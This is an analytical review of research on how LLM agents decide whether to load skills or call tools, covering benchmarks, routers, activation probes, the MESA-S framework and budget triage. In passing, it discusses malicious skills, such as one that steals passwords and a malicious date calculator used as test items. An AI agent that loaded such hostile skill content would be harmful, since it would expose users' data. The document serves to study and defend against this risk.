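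The same model can have a recognition problem in one harness and mainly an execution problem in another. In Claude Code, four of the eight models (DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen) lose more from recognition than from execution, but in Codex all eight lose more from execution. DeepSeek's trigger rate doubles in Codex, while its score on the skills it opens barely changes. GPT-5.5 opens skills equally often in both harnesses but follows them less well in Codex. Claude Code has a dedicated tool for loading skills, whereas in Codex the agent opens the skill's file itself. The harnesses also differ in other ways, including the number of turns allowed, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

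The columns do not multiply exactly to the overall score, probably because they cover slightly different sets of runs. For DeepSeek in Claude Code, 0.324 × 0.621 is 0.20, but the reported overall score is 0.250. In a check on the formula's weights, Han and colleagues give 0.195 for the same combination, which is closer to the product. The mismatch is too small to change which of the two possible gains is larger for either DeepSeek or GPT-5.5.

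A more serious concern is that agents may open the skill on easier tasks. DeepSeek opened it on only about 57 of the 177 tasks. If those tasks matched the description most plainly, their procedures may also have been the simplest to follow, and 0.621 would be too high an estimate for the rest. But in Codex, DeepSeek opened the skill on about twice as many tasks, and its score on them was only 0.011 lower. GLM's score fell by 0.032. The additional tasks can't have been much harder, unless Codex also made skills easier to follow.

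Han and colleagues also put the full text of the skill into the agent's initial instructions in Codex. This raised overall scores most for models that had seldom opened skills. The gains were largest for skills with obscure names, such as "moltbook-validator" and "tdd". When a model used the skill both with and without the text in its initial instructions, its scores were similar, so having the text from the start did little to improve execution.

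An agent may score low on execution because it skipped a step it could have carried out. Han and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3 in Codex as reading skills and then skipping parts of them. The score measures whether the agent followed the skill, not whether it did the task well. To see how the two are related, the researchers compared each of 779 runs in which the agent had opened the skill with a run by the same model on the same task without a library. Agents that scored above about 0.5 completed more of the task than they did without the library, and those that scored lower completed less. One explanation is that an agent commits to an unfamiliar tool or format and then doesn't follow through.

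### The skill that nobody opens

In another test in Claude Code, Han and colleagues used libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Most of the loss occurred between 1 and 10 skills, and little changed after that. Agents rarely opened the wrong skill, and when they did, it usually had a broad description, such as "software-architecture". In nearly all the additional failures, the agent opened no skill.

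This seems to conflict with Li's result, where the models repeatedly chose the wrong skill. Choosing the wrong skill was the only mistake possible under Li's rules, but the two experiments also used different models, tasks and library sizes. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) measured both kinds of choice with the same models and skills.

In one study, researchers took 82 tasks with known relevant skills and added up to 10,000 irrelevant skills from a public marketplace. Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) attempted the tasks, choosing for themselves which skills to open. In a separate test, the models received the same tasks and skill lists but were asked only to select up to five skills.

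| Irrelevant skills added | Relevant skills opened during the work | Relevant skills selected when only choosing | Runs that opened no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 98.4% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 91.5% | 12.7% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 88.7% | 27.3% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 73.9% | 51.6% |

Both effects appear in the table. The models became worse at selecting skills as the library grew, but far more slowly than Li's models did. The tests are not equivalent, because these models could name five skills and the irrelevant skills were a random sample with few close lookalikes. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, agents working on a task opened barely a quarter of the relevant ones, although the same models could pick out nearly three-quarters when selecting skills was their only task. Most of the skills the agents did open were relevant.

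To find out why, Liu and colleagues took ten of the tasks and replaced the text of the 1,000 irrelevant entries with placeholders of about the same length. The agents opened 74% of the relevant skills when there were no irrelevant ones, 19% when the irrelevant entries had their original text, and 64% when they had placeholders. The content of the irrelevant entries therefore caused much more of the drop than the length of the list. Replacing only the descriptions and keeping the names helped almost as much as replacing all the text.

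Instructing the agents to consider skills before starting work raised the share only to 45%. When the agents planned which skills to use, their plans named 40% of the relevant ones, compared with 71% when the same models only had to choose skills. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control task, but opened only one of them and failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that each description acts as a conditional instruction ("load this skill if …") that the agent has to keep track of while doing the task. That would explain the results, but nobody has tested it by examining the models' internal workings.

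Liu and colleagues provide some of the best support for Unlu's claim at this step. The models could identify most of the relevant skills when asked, but they did not use that ability while working, which is a failure of control. Choosing skills before starting the task removed much of the harm caused by irrelevant ones. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the models solved 38.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts. When a separate call to the model first narrowed the library to at most five skills, they solved 51.6%, the same as with no irrelevant skills and no separate call. The extra call also cut the amount of text the model had to process by almost three-quarters.

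However, not opening a relevant skill doesn't always hurt performance. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the tasks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the share of relevant skills it opened fell from 81% to 31%, but the number of tasks it solved fell only from 24 to 23. It may have judged correctly that it didn't need the skills, or it may have overlooked them and been capable enough to succeed anyway. Only the first would be evidence of self-knowledge. GPT-5.4 solved fewer tasks to begin with, and its total fell from 20 to 16.

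Newer models may be better at opening skills, since the agents in *Learning by Doing* nearly always read one. That result doesn't show how they would perform when given a thousand irrelevant skill descriptions.

### What a short description leaves out

Some skills are hard to recognise because their listings contain too little information. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a public collection of about 80,000 skills, in which the median description had 21 words and the median full text 704. The study used 75 tasks with expert-verified answers to test programs that search the collection for the skill a task needs. Three standard programs ranked a correct skill first on 56%, 64% and 68% of tasks when they had access to the full text, but on 19%, 25% and 24% when they had only names and descriptions.

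Better descriptions might close some of this gap. The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini write new descriptions of the correct skills from their full text, without seeing the tasks. Accuracy without the full text rose to between 53% and 61%. But the incorrect skills kept their old descriptions, so the correct ones may have stood out simply because theirs were fuller.

A fairer comparison came from training two copies of a small search program on the same examples. One was given only names and descriptions, both during and after training, and reached 51%. The other was given the full text and reached 65%. This suggests that much of the original loss arose because the standard programs used short descriptions poorly, while the 14-point gap between the two copies came from information missing from the descriptions.

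Li found that adding the full instructions to the list made no difference, probably because they were generic templates, such as "Execute the calculation and return the result". These contain nothing to help a model choose, whereas real skills contain names of tools, file formats and special cases.

An agent that can reason might get more out of 21 words than a search program does. Chen and colleagues tested this with GAVEL, a router (a component that picks skills) that draws on the agent's own model. When someone installs a skill, the model reads its full text once, and GAVEL stores a compressed record of the model's internal activity. When a task arrives, GAVEL compares the model's activity on the task with these records and draws up a shortlist. The model then processes each shortlisted skill together with the task, and GAVEL adds up three scores:

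total = g + αL + γV

Here g is the match from the first comparison, L is how probable the model finds the wording of the task after reading the skill, and V is how strongly it favours "yes" over "no" when asked whether the skill provides what the task needs. The weights α and γ put the scores on a common scale. (This α is unrelated to the one in Li's curve.)

Given a list of skill descriptions, the open model Qwen3-32B opened the right skill on 1.1% of the tasks in Han and colleagues' benchmark. With GAVEL, it did so on 90.9%. The model was the same in both cases, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it already had the ability to choose.

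Another of their results weakens that conclusion. Two separate search programs, with no access to Qwen's internal activity, chose the right skill on 89.7% of the tasks, or about two tasks fewer. Nearly all of the gain on this benchmark could therefore have come from taking the decision away from the working agent. But those programs loaded a skill on every task, while GAVEL can decline to load one.

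GAVEL's advantage is clearer on SRA-Bench, which has 26,262 candidate skills and where it beat the best competing system by 13.4 points. The newer model Qwen3.8-27B scored 12.2 points lower when it chose from 20 shortlisted descriptions than when GAVEL used it to choose. Replacing the descriptions with the full text of all 20 skills did not close the gap for Qwen3-32B, so missing information is only part of the explanation.

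Agents often discover that they need a skill only after starting a task. Chen and colleagues wrote 372 simulated conversations in which the need arises from a user's request, a tool's output, the agent's own plan or the discovery that it has loaded the wrong skill. Choosing skills by their descriptions worked fairly well after the agent had loaded the wrong one, because by then it had summed up what was missing. It worked badly when the need came from a plan the agent had just written, because the plan's details could be matched only against a skill's full text.

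How well a model chooses from a very large library also depends on how capable the model is. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes a system in which a model searches the library. The cost of a search hardly changed as the library grew from 1,000 to 79,141 skills, but accuracy dropped at 50,000 skills and above when GPT-5.4 mini did the searching.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much agents would gain from better skill selection. Four coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on the 75 tasks 14.9% of the time with no skills, 27.6% with the top choice of the researchers' own router, and 32.7% with the skills that experts had marked as correct. Replacing that router with a perfect one would add about five percentage points, and the agents would still fail about two-thirds of the time. Some of those failures may not be due to poor execution or ability, because the agents received only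 the names and descriptions of the correct skills and may have left some unopened.

### Opening skills that don't apply

A high trigger rate can also come from opening skills too readily, since an agent that opened every skill it saw would have a perfect trigger rate. A fair measure, like the psychologists' d′, needs the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate.

Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but did not need its procedure, and tested six models on them in Claude Code. The models that scored best on the main tasks tended to open the skill unnecessarily most often. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest trigger rates, made most of the unnecessary openings on tasks where the models differed. There were only nine such tasks, so the ranking is uncertain, but it suggests that a trigger rate of 97% partly reflects a general readiness to open skills.

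Some routers can decline to return a skill. The router in *SkillBrowser* (2026) discards candidates below a minimum score and abstains when no skill meets an explicit requirement of the task. This protects an agent from skills that don't fit the request, but it helps less with the requests that GPT-5.5 and Opus got wrong, because most of those asked for a document on the skill's own topic. To avoid opening the skill in those cases, an agent has to recognise that the procedure would add nothing to what it can already do.

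## Deciding whether to rely on a skill or tool

A skill's benefit depends on how well the agent would have done without it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this benefit by running each of 87 tasks with and without skills that people have selected and reviewed. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, agents passed 33.9% of trials without skills and 50.5% with them. The gain ranged from 4.1 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1.

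The benchmark's first release, which had 84 evaluated tasks and seven combinations, broke the gains down by field. (*SkillsBench* has since changed some of its tasks and skills, so *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions.)

| Field | Passed without skills | Passed with skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 34.2% | 86.1% | 51.9 |
| Manufacturing | 1.0% | 42.9% | 41.9 |
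| Finance | 12.5% | 27.6% | 15.1 |
| Mathematics | 41.3% | 47.3% | 6.0 |
| Software engineering | 34.4% | 38.9% | 4.5 |

The researchers attribute this to training, which teaches models a great deal about programming and mathematics but little about the procedures of a hospital or a factory. In one task, the agent has to use American river records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of trials passed. With a skill that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses, 68.5% passed.

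An agent shouldn't load a skill just because it doubts itself. Without skills, agents failed about two-thirds of the software engineering tasks, so they had plenty of room to improve, but the skills seldom supplied what the agents lacked. An agent therefore needs to estimate both its own chance of success and how much the skill would raise that chance.

These gains were measured under favourable conditions. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that almost all the evidence for skills comes from experiments in which someone picked the right skill for the task and the agent had no memory of earlier work.

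### When a relevant skill does harm

Even the reviewed skills lowered the average pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks in the first release, in one case by 39.3 points. To find out why, Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills in the current release. Some skills recommended an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. Others replaced the model's own good approach with a generic one, or required software that the agent couldn't debug. However, the losses they list for these tasks are small. A drop of 5.6 points is three runs out of 54, which could easily be luck.

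Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for harm more systematically. They took tasks from two benchmarks, added similar skills from two public sharing sites, and ran Claude Opus 4.6 with different skills or none. They blamed a skill for a failure if the agent failed with it but passed the same task without a skill or with a different one. After inspecting the runs by hand, they confirmed 125 such failures. They also found 182 cases in which the agent passed both times, but the skill at least doubled the time or the number of tokens it used.

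In 86 of the 125 failures, a skill that looked relevant led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out. Few failures came from obviously irrelevant skills. The extra costs came mostly from unnecessary work, such as running every check on a skill's list when the task needed only one or two.

Declining the skill would have prevented only some of these failures. The agent passed with no skill in 38 cases and with a different skill in the other 87. Dong and colleagues kept the no-skill comparison whenever the agent passed both ways, so in those 87 cases it had probably also failed without a skill and needed a better one.

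Each comparison also rests on single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (Guo, Sui and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. On 199 reasoning and calculation tasks, the success rate was 81.4% with no skill, 83.4% with the right skill and 78.4% with the closest wrong one. The wrong skill turned a correct answer into an incorrect one on 12 tasks, but only six of those failures persisted when the researchers reran the tasks. Skills wasted resources far more often than they caused harm. Even the right skill used more resources without changing the result on 142 of the 199 tasks.

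Skills do more harm when an agent loads them indiscriminately. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on 360 tasks involving live economic data. The agents completed 28.1% of the tasks without skills, 28.3% with the five skills that best matched the task, and 11.4% with all 50 skills in the library. Providing five skills raised the success rate from 44.0% to 48.0% on the 150 tasks for which the library had a directly matching skill, but lowered it from 16.7% to about 14% on the other 210. The search always returned five skills, so an agent had to recognise for itself when none was worth using.

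### Calling a tool for an answer the model already has

The same decision arises with tools. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define tool overuse as using a tool on a question the model could have answered without one. They first test a model without tools, then offer it tools and count how often it uses them on the questions it had answered correctly:

overuse = share of questions answered correctly without tools × share of those on which the model uses a tool

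On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B used tools unnecessarily on 66% of problems and Mistral-7B on 30%. Part of this gap reflects ability, because a model that can solve more problems without tools has more opportunities to overuse them. Llama solved about 82% of the problems without tools and Mistral about 51%. The fairer comparison of their judgement is how often they used tools on the problems they could solve without them, which was roughly 80% for Llama and 60% for Mistral.

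Unnecessary tool calls can lower accuracy as well as take time. On harder maths problems, GPT-4o-mini got 73.0% right without tools and 54.5% with them, when it made about 2.6 calls per question. On questions about recent facts, tools raised its accuracy from 44% to 56%, so refusing all tools would make it less accurate on those questions.

Qian and colleagues tried to teach models when they need a tool, using questions that can be only partly answered from memory. To name the latest chip from Tim Cook's company, for example, a model can recall that Cook runs Apple but has to look up the chip. The training examples broke each question into steps and explained why each step did or didn't need a tool. Across all the tests, the trained models used 24% fewer tools and scored 37% higher on average. Overuse on GSM8K fell to 38% for Llama and 16% for Mistral. On the harder maths problems it barely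 fell for Llama, which still ran code for calculations such as 30 × 40 ÷ 2.

This training probably didn't teach the models about themselves. GPT-4o, guided by the source data, labelled the steps that needed a tool, and every model, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, was trained on the same labels. But without tools, the smallest model solved 17% of the harder maths problems and the largest solved 70%, so they can't all have needed help with the same steps. The models could have learned which kinds of question usually need a tool, which is useful but doesn't require knowledge of their own abilities.

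Newer models still overuse tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models called tools an average of 0.93 times per simple question, only slightly less often than for complex ones. Access to tools lowered Gemini 3's average score by about 11%. Models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers used tools more than other models, perhaps because that training rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reaches it.

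Telling a model to use fewer tools can also prevent calls it needs. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls on every kind of task, including hard ones where the model needed the tool. Asking models to reason before acting had the same drawback.

### Reading the decision from a model's activations

If a model has a signal that it needs help but doesn't act on it, the harness could read the signal directly. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MeCo, a method that does this with a probe.

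To build the probe, the researchers had a leading commercial model write questions, along with yes-or-no answers about whether each one required a tool. They recorded the activations of the model under study as it processed these examples under two instructions, one calling for strong metacognition and one for weak. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other and used the direction along which the differences varied most as the probe.

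For each new question, the model outputs "Yes" or "No" to using a tool, followed by a brief explanation. MeCo measures how far the model's activations at that first word lie along the probe's direction. Correct "Yes" answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones, while correct "No" answers tend to score lower than incorrect ones, so MeCo uses a separate threshold for each word to decide whether to keep the answer. The researchers set the thresholds on questions for which they already knew the right decision.

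The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on Metatool, a benchmark of 1,040 questions, when the prompt contained only a short instruction and the question. For the second column of results, the researchers applied a threshold to the probability of the word "Yes", without looking inside the model. The last column is for models they had trained on 4,000 examples of such decisions.

| Model | Model's own answer | With probability threshold | With MeCo | Own answer after training |
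|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3 | 62.7 | 74.0 | 80.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5 | 73.1 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.8 | 73.7 | 79.6 | 77.7 |

MeCo improved every model's decisions, and for the two Llama models it clearly beat the probability threshold. The activations therefore contained useful information that the model's answer didn't reflect. But simpler methods often worked about as well. A longer prompt with reasons for using tools and five examples raised Llama-3-70B to 84.6%, and adding MeCo improved that by less than a percentage point. On a separate test of when to search for information, the probability threshold raised Llama-3-8B from 63% to 75%, and MeCo raised it to 76%.

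The scoring also limits what these results show about self-knowledge. Each question had a label that was the same for every model, and a decision counted as correct if it matched the label. In the search test, questions about recent news were labeled as needing a search, and questions about well-known facts were labeled as not needing one. GPT-4-turbo scored slightly lower than the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4-turbo having more recent information and so searching less. If they are right, GPT-4-turbo lost points for judging its own knowledge correctly.

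Li and colleagues scored only the model's decision about whether to use a tool, not whether it then used the tool properly or gave a better answer.

### MESA-S and its three ideas from psychology

MeCo bases the decision on one number about the model. Unlu argues that an agent needs two, because doubting its own ability doesn't give it a reason to trust an available skill. Unlu's framework, MESA-S (Metacognitive Skills for Agents, Single-agent), was published in April 2026 and adapts three ideas from psychology.

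The first idea comes from research on judgements of learning, in which people predict how well they will remember something they have studied. Predictions made immediately after study are unreliable, but those made after a short delay are much more accurate. The usual explanation is that an item is still fresh in the mind right after study, whereas later the person has to try to retrieve it and learns something from the attempt. MESA-S accordingly doesn't load a skill as soon as its description matches. The agent first runs a cheap probe, a small test of whether it can manage alone, and loads the full skill only if the probe suggests that it can't. (This probe is a step in the agent's work, unlike MeCo's probe, which is a measurement of activations.)

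Unlu also draws on the region of proximal learning, the finding that people tend to spend study time on material of intermediate difficulty, where studying helps most. For an agent, this would mean getting help with tasks it can't quite do alone. MESA-S instead distinguishes three kinds of help: loading a procedure, looking up a fact or calculating something, and checking a result with a test. These categories are sensible, but they describe the kind of help a task needs and don't identify tasks of intermediate difficulty.

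The third idea is epistemic vigilance, the habit of considering whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning before believing her. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes it as directed outward, at a source, while metacognition is generally directed inward. MESA-S turns it into a measure of trust in a skill's source. Unlu adds a precaution based on the finding that people who search the internet come to overestimate their own knowledge. After an agent consults a skill, MESA-S discounts any rise in the agent's self-confidence unless a check or a trusted source supports it.

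Li and colleagues give an example of agents relying on a skill without checking it. They had an agent write skills in one session for use in a new one. In a task about a scanned object, the agent insisted in the skill that the measurements were in millimetres and included a conversion. Both runs that used the skill applied the conversion without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The graders later accepted the millimetre reading as well, but neither run had checked the units. With self-written skills, three leading combinations of model and harness had pass rates 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Bad advice can't explain the whole drop, since the agents often never opened the skills.

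Each skill has a metacognitive card that lists the kind of help the skill gives, its trust rating, and a short probe for testing whether the agent can do the task without it. Suppose a user asks how many working days lie between two dates, and the library has a date calculator from an unknown author. The agent reads the card and tries a small part of the calculation. If that goes well, it answers without the skill. Otherwise, it considers the trust rating before opening the skill, and may look for a safer source of help.

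A trust rating is only as reliable as whoever assigns it. Someone who writes a malicious skill would rate it as trustworthy, so the rating has to come from someone else, such as the library's operator. Unlu envisages the agent updating its trust as it goes, but doesn't say where the first rating would come from. Vigilance about motives also wouldn't catch most of the failures Dong and colleagues found, in which a skill looked relevant but led the agent to do part of the task wrongly.

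After a failure, MESA-S revises a card only if the agent was confident. This follows the hypercorrection effect, the finding that people learn most readily from mistakes they made with high confidence.

### An equation in which self-confidence cancels out

Unlu expresses the decision as a formula for the best action, a*, from the set of available actions, A:

a* = argmax over a in A of [ α · p_self · U(direct) + (1 − α) · V(a) · p_source(a) · U(offload) − λ · cost(a) ]

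Here p_self is the agent's confidence that it can do the task alone, and p_source(a) is its confidence that outside help would work. V(a) is its trust in the source. U(direct) and U(offload) are the values of succeeding alone and with help, α sets the balance between them, and λ sets how much cost matters. "Argmax" means the agent picks the action with the highest total.

The formula doesn't work as Unlu intends, because an agent following it literally would choose the same action however confident it was. The first term, which contains self-confidence, doesn't depend on the action a, so it adds the same amount to every option. For example, with α at 0.5 and U(direct) at 1, raising self-confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to every total. The formula also omits a term that Unlu announces for the conflict between self-confidence and the highest source-confidence.

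The first problem is easy to repair by giving direct answering and each form of help separate scores:

score of answering directly = α · p_self · U(direct)

score of using skill a = (1 − α) · V(a) · p_source(a) · U(offload) − λ · cost(a)

Suppose α is 0.5, both values of success are 1, and the agent is 70% confident in itself. Answering directly then scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A skill has a source-confidence of 0.95, and loading it subtracts 0.05 from the score. If the agent's trust in the source is 0.4, the skill scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.14, and the agent should answer directly. If its trust is 0.95, the skill scores 0.40, and the agent should load it. The decision changes when trust reaches about 0.84.

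Self-confidence now also affects the choice. If it rises to 0.9, answering directly scores 0.45 and beats even the trusted skill. Under the original formula, the agent would have loaded the distrusted skill in all these cases, because the skill adds 0.14 and any amount above zero would be enough. This assumes that direct answering gets nothing from the second term and incurs no penalty.

Even the repaired version treats a malicious skill as useless rather than harmful, because low trust can only reduce the benefit towards zero. But a skill that steals passwords does much more damage than a wrong answer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a skill is malicious, and that the damage would be ten times as bad as a success is good. Ignoring the weights and the penalty for loading the skill, using it is worth 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 10, or about 0.40, while the agent's own attempt is worth 0.70. The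 agent should therefore decline the skill even though it trusts the source at 95%.

### The test of 150 items

None of this affected Unlu's experiment, because MESA-S ran as a structured prompt with instructions for how to decide, and the system never computed the formula. Unlu tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 150 items with seven prompts: a direct baseline, a baseline with an instruction to reflect, the full MESA-S prompt, and four versions of MESA-S that each left out one part.

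The items came in three groups of 50. The knowledge items mixed trivial questions such as "What is 2+2?" with questions that needed current information, such as stock prices. The gating items offered skills that were relevant but malicious or out of date, including a malicious date calculator. The verification items mixed trivial sums with well-known trick questions. The table shows the share of items the model handled correctly.

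| Prompt | Knowledge | Gating | Verification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct baseline | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Reflection baseline | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| MESA-S without the cheap probe | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| MESA-S without vigilance | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| MESA-S without the discount on self-confidence | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MESA-S without separate confidences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
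| Full MESA-S | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Leaving out the probe or the vigilance instructions led to more bad decisions about loading skills. The other two parts, including the framework's central idea of separating self-confidence from source-confidence, could each be removed without changing the results. Unlu attributes this to the test items, which contained no situations where those parts would matter, and claims support only for the probe and vigilance.

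The comparison with the baselines is harder to interpret because the scores seem to reflect the choice of signal, not the quality of the final answer. Unlu credits MESA-S with issuing the right signal, such as CALL_TOOL for a question about current prices, VERIFY for a trick question and STOP for a trivial one. One of the trick questions is the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. It is so widely discussed that a model as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro would be very unlikely to get it wrong, especially after reflecting. The baselines may have lost these points because they didn't ask for verification.

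If so, it matters whether the baseline prompts offered the same labels, which Unlu does not report. A model that isn't offered "VERIFY" as an answer will fail every item that requires it, however well it judges its own limits. The same applies to the gating items, where both baselines scored zero. A fair baseline would list the available labels with a one-line explanation of each and leave out the rest of MESA-S.

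The items also closely match the parts of the framework, with malicious skills used to test vigilance and questions about current events used to test self-confidence. Every score in the three groups is 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, which suggests the items came in blocks the model got entirely right or entirely wrong. If so, the 150 items amount to far fewer independent tests. Unlu reports a significant difference between leaving out the probe (40 of 50 correct) and leaving out vigilance (25 of 50), but that calculation assumes 50 independent items.

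The study does support the narrower conclusion that, on simple cases, a strong model can follow a prompt that spells out how to treat untrusted skills and when to test itself first. The two instructions prevented different mistakes. This is useful to someone writing a harness, although it isn't yet known whether the same prompt would work in the middle of a long task.

Simple prompts may not be enough to improve how a model decides when to use a skill. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Training the model on examples of when to use a skill and when to skip it improved its success rate, but neither a prompt that discouraged unnecessary use of skills nor an explicit option to skip them did. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more capable and may follow such prompts better.

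### Comparing runs with and without the skill

Guo and colleagues offer a more direct way to decide. Their method, SkillApt, keeps a record of how the same model performed on past tasks both with and without a particular skill. Each past task counts as 1 if only the run with the skill succeeded, 0 if only the run without it succeeded, and ½ if the skill made no difference to the outcome. For a new task, SkillApt finds the five most similar past tasks and computes

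score = (0.5 + Σ w·y) / (1 + Σ w)

where y is a past task's value and w is its similarity to the new one. The agent loads the skill if the score exceeds 0.5. In effect, it does so if the skill helped more than it harmed on similar tasks. With no record, the score is exactly 0.5 and the agent works alone.

The method needs results from runs without the skill, because success with a skill doesn't show that the skill helped. The record contained 240 pairs of runs, each with one run using the skill and one without it. The agent succeeded with the skill in 227 pairs, but in 204 of those it also succeeded without it. It succeeded only with the skill in 23 pairs and only without it in seven. When the researchers kept only the results with the skill, the method loaded skills on 99.4% of new tasks.

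The test of SkillApt used GPT-5.6 Terra, 20 skills and 160 new tasks in logic and medical calculation. For comparison, the same model read the text of the task and the skill and decided whether to use the skill.

| Who decides | Tasks solved | Skill loaded | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the agent always works alone) | 81.9% | 0% | 856 |
| The model, from the text | 91.3% | 98.8% | 1,812 |
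| SkillApt, from the record | 91.3% | 26.3% | 1,189 |

SkillApt achieved the same success as the model's own decisions while loading about a quarter as many skills. The model apparently judged whether a skill was relevant, which it almost always was, without recognising how often it could do the task alone. The extra skills did no overall harm to accuracy, so the model wasn't wrong to load nearly everything if only success mattered. On a second set of 12 skills, SkillApt solved 87.1% of tasks and the model solved 84.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

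The record is a form of self-knowledge that an outside observer could have compiled, much like the accuracy tracking that Yax and colleagues found in trained models. SkillApt needed 12 pairs of runs per skill to build it, which the token counts exclude, and a new model would need a new record. This much testing is practical for a few heavily used skills but not for a public library of 80,000.

Across the 240 pairs, an agent that never loaded a skill would have succeeded 211 times, one that always did 227 times, and an oracle that loaded the skill only when it helped 234 times. Compared with always loading, better decisions would therefore use far fewer tokens on these tasks but prevent at most seven failures. Harder tasks leave more failures to prevent, but better decisions about loading skills would not necessarily prevent them. Among the failures that *Skill or Skip?* could still attribute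 on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, 7.2% came from a wrong decision about which skill or function to use, 40.3% from missing knowledge about the software, and 52.5% from mistakes in later reasoning.

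## Dividing effort among tasks under a budget

Loading a skill is a decision about a single task. An agent with thirty bug reports and a limited number of tokens must also decide which bugs to attempt, in what order, and how much effort to spend on each. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a model could judge each contract separately. Under a shared budget, every attempt uses tokens that another task might need, so the agent has to estimate how many tokens each task will take as well as its chance of success. Attempting three less certain tasks at 5,000 tokens each may be better than spending 20,000 on one it would almost certainly complete.

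### One plan, made in advance

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, designed a test of this kind of planning. A model first attempts every problem once, in separate sessions, and the researchers record whether it was right and how many tokens it used. They divide the problems into pools of about 30 and give the model a budget for each pool:

budget = α × (total tokens the model used on the pool in the first run)

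Most results are for α = 0.5, a budget that covers half of the original work. The model sees the problems and the budget, but not its earlier results or token use. It returns an ordered list of problems to attempt, with a number of tokens for each, and can't change this plan later. Every problem is worth one point, so the model can't infer difficulty from the points.

The researchers then score the plan in two ways against the records of the first run, without any new attempts. When allocations are advisory, each problem uses as much of the budget as it needed in the first run, regardless of what the model allotted. The run stops at the first problem that needs more than the remaining budget. When allocations are binding, a problem that needed more than its allotment in the first run scores zero. Each problem uses its whole allotment, even if it needed less in the first run.

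The main measure is triage efficiency:

efficiency = (V_plan − V_random) / (V_oracle − V_random)

V_plan is the number of problems the plan solves. V_random is the average for 1,000 random orders, and V_oracle is the most that a planner with full knowledge of the records could solve. A perfect plan scores 1, a plan that matches the random average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Suppose a model solved problem A with 1,000 tokens, B with 2,000 and C with 3,000, and spent 6,000 on D without solving it. At α = 0.5, the budget is 6,000 tokens. The oracle spends it all on A, B and C and solves all three. A random order solves only the problems that come before D, because D either uses up the budget or no longer fits. D is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so random orders solve (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.5 problems on average.

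| Plan, with tokens allotted | Solved if advisory | Efficiency if advisory | Solved if binding | Efficiency if binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,000), B (2,000), C (3,000) | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.00 |
| A (500), B (1,000), C (1,500) | 3 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D (3,000), A (1,000), B (2,000) | 0 | −1.00 | 2 | 0.33 |

The second plan chooses the right problems but gives each only half the tokens it needs, so it solves nothing when the allocations are binding. The third plan starts with D, the hopeless problem. Binding allocations improve its score because the limit on D leaves enough tokens for A and B.

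### Fair choices, poor allocations

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and GLM 5.1, but none of the strongest models of late 2026. The problems came from four benchmarks: AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

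At half budget, mean efficiency was 0.10 with advisory allocations and −0.60 with binding ones. The plans missed 50% of the points the oracle could earn when allocations were advisory and 88% when they were binding. Efficiency was lower with binding allocations in 118 of the 120 combinations of configuration and benchmark.

The models had some ability to choose problems they could solve. With advisory allocations, they had solved about 40% of the problems their plans reached, compared with about a quarter of those they left off their lists. But they listed far more problems than their budget covered, and about a quarter of all problems were listed but never reached.

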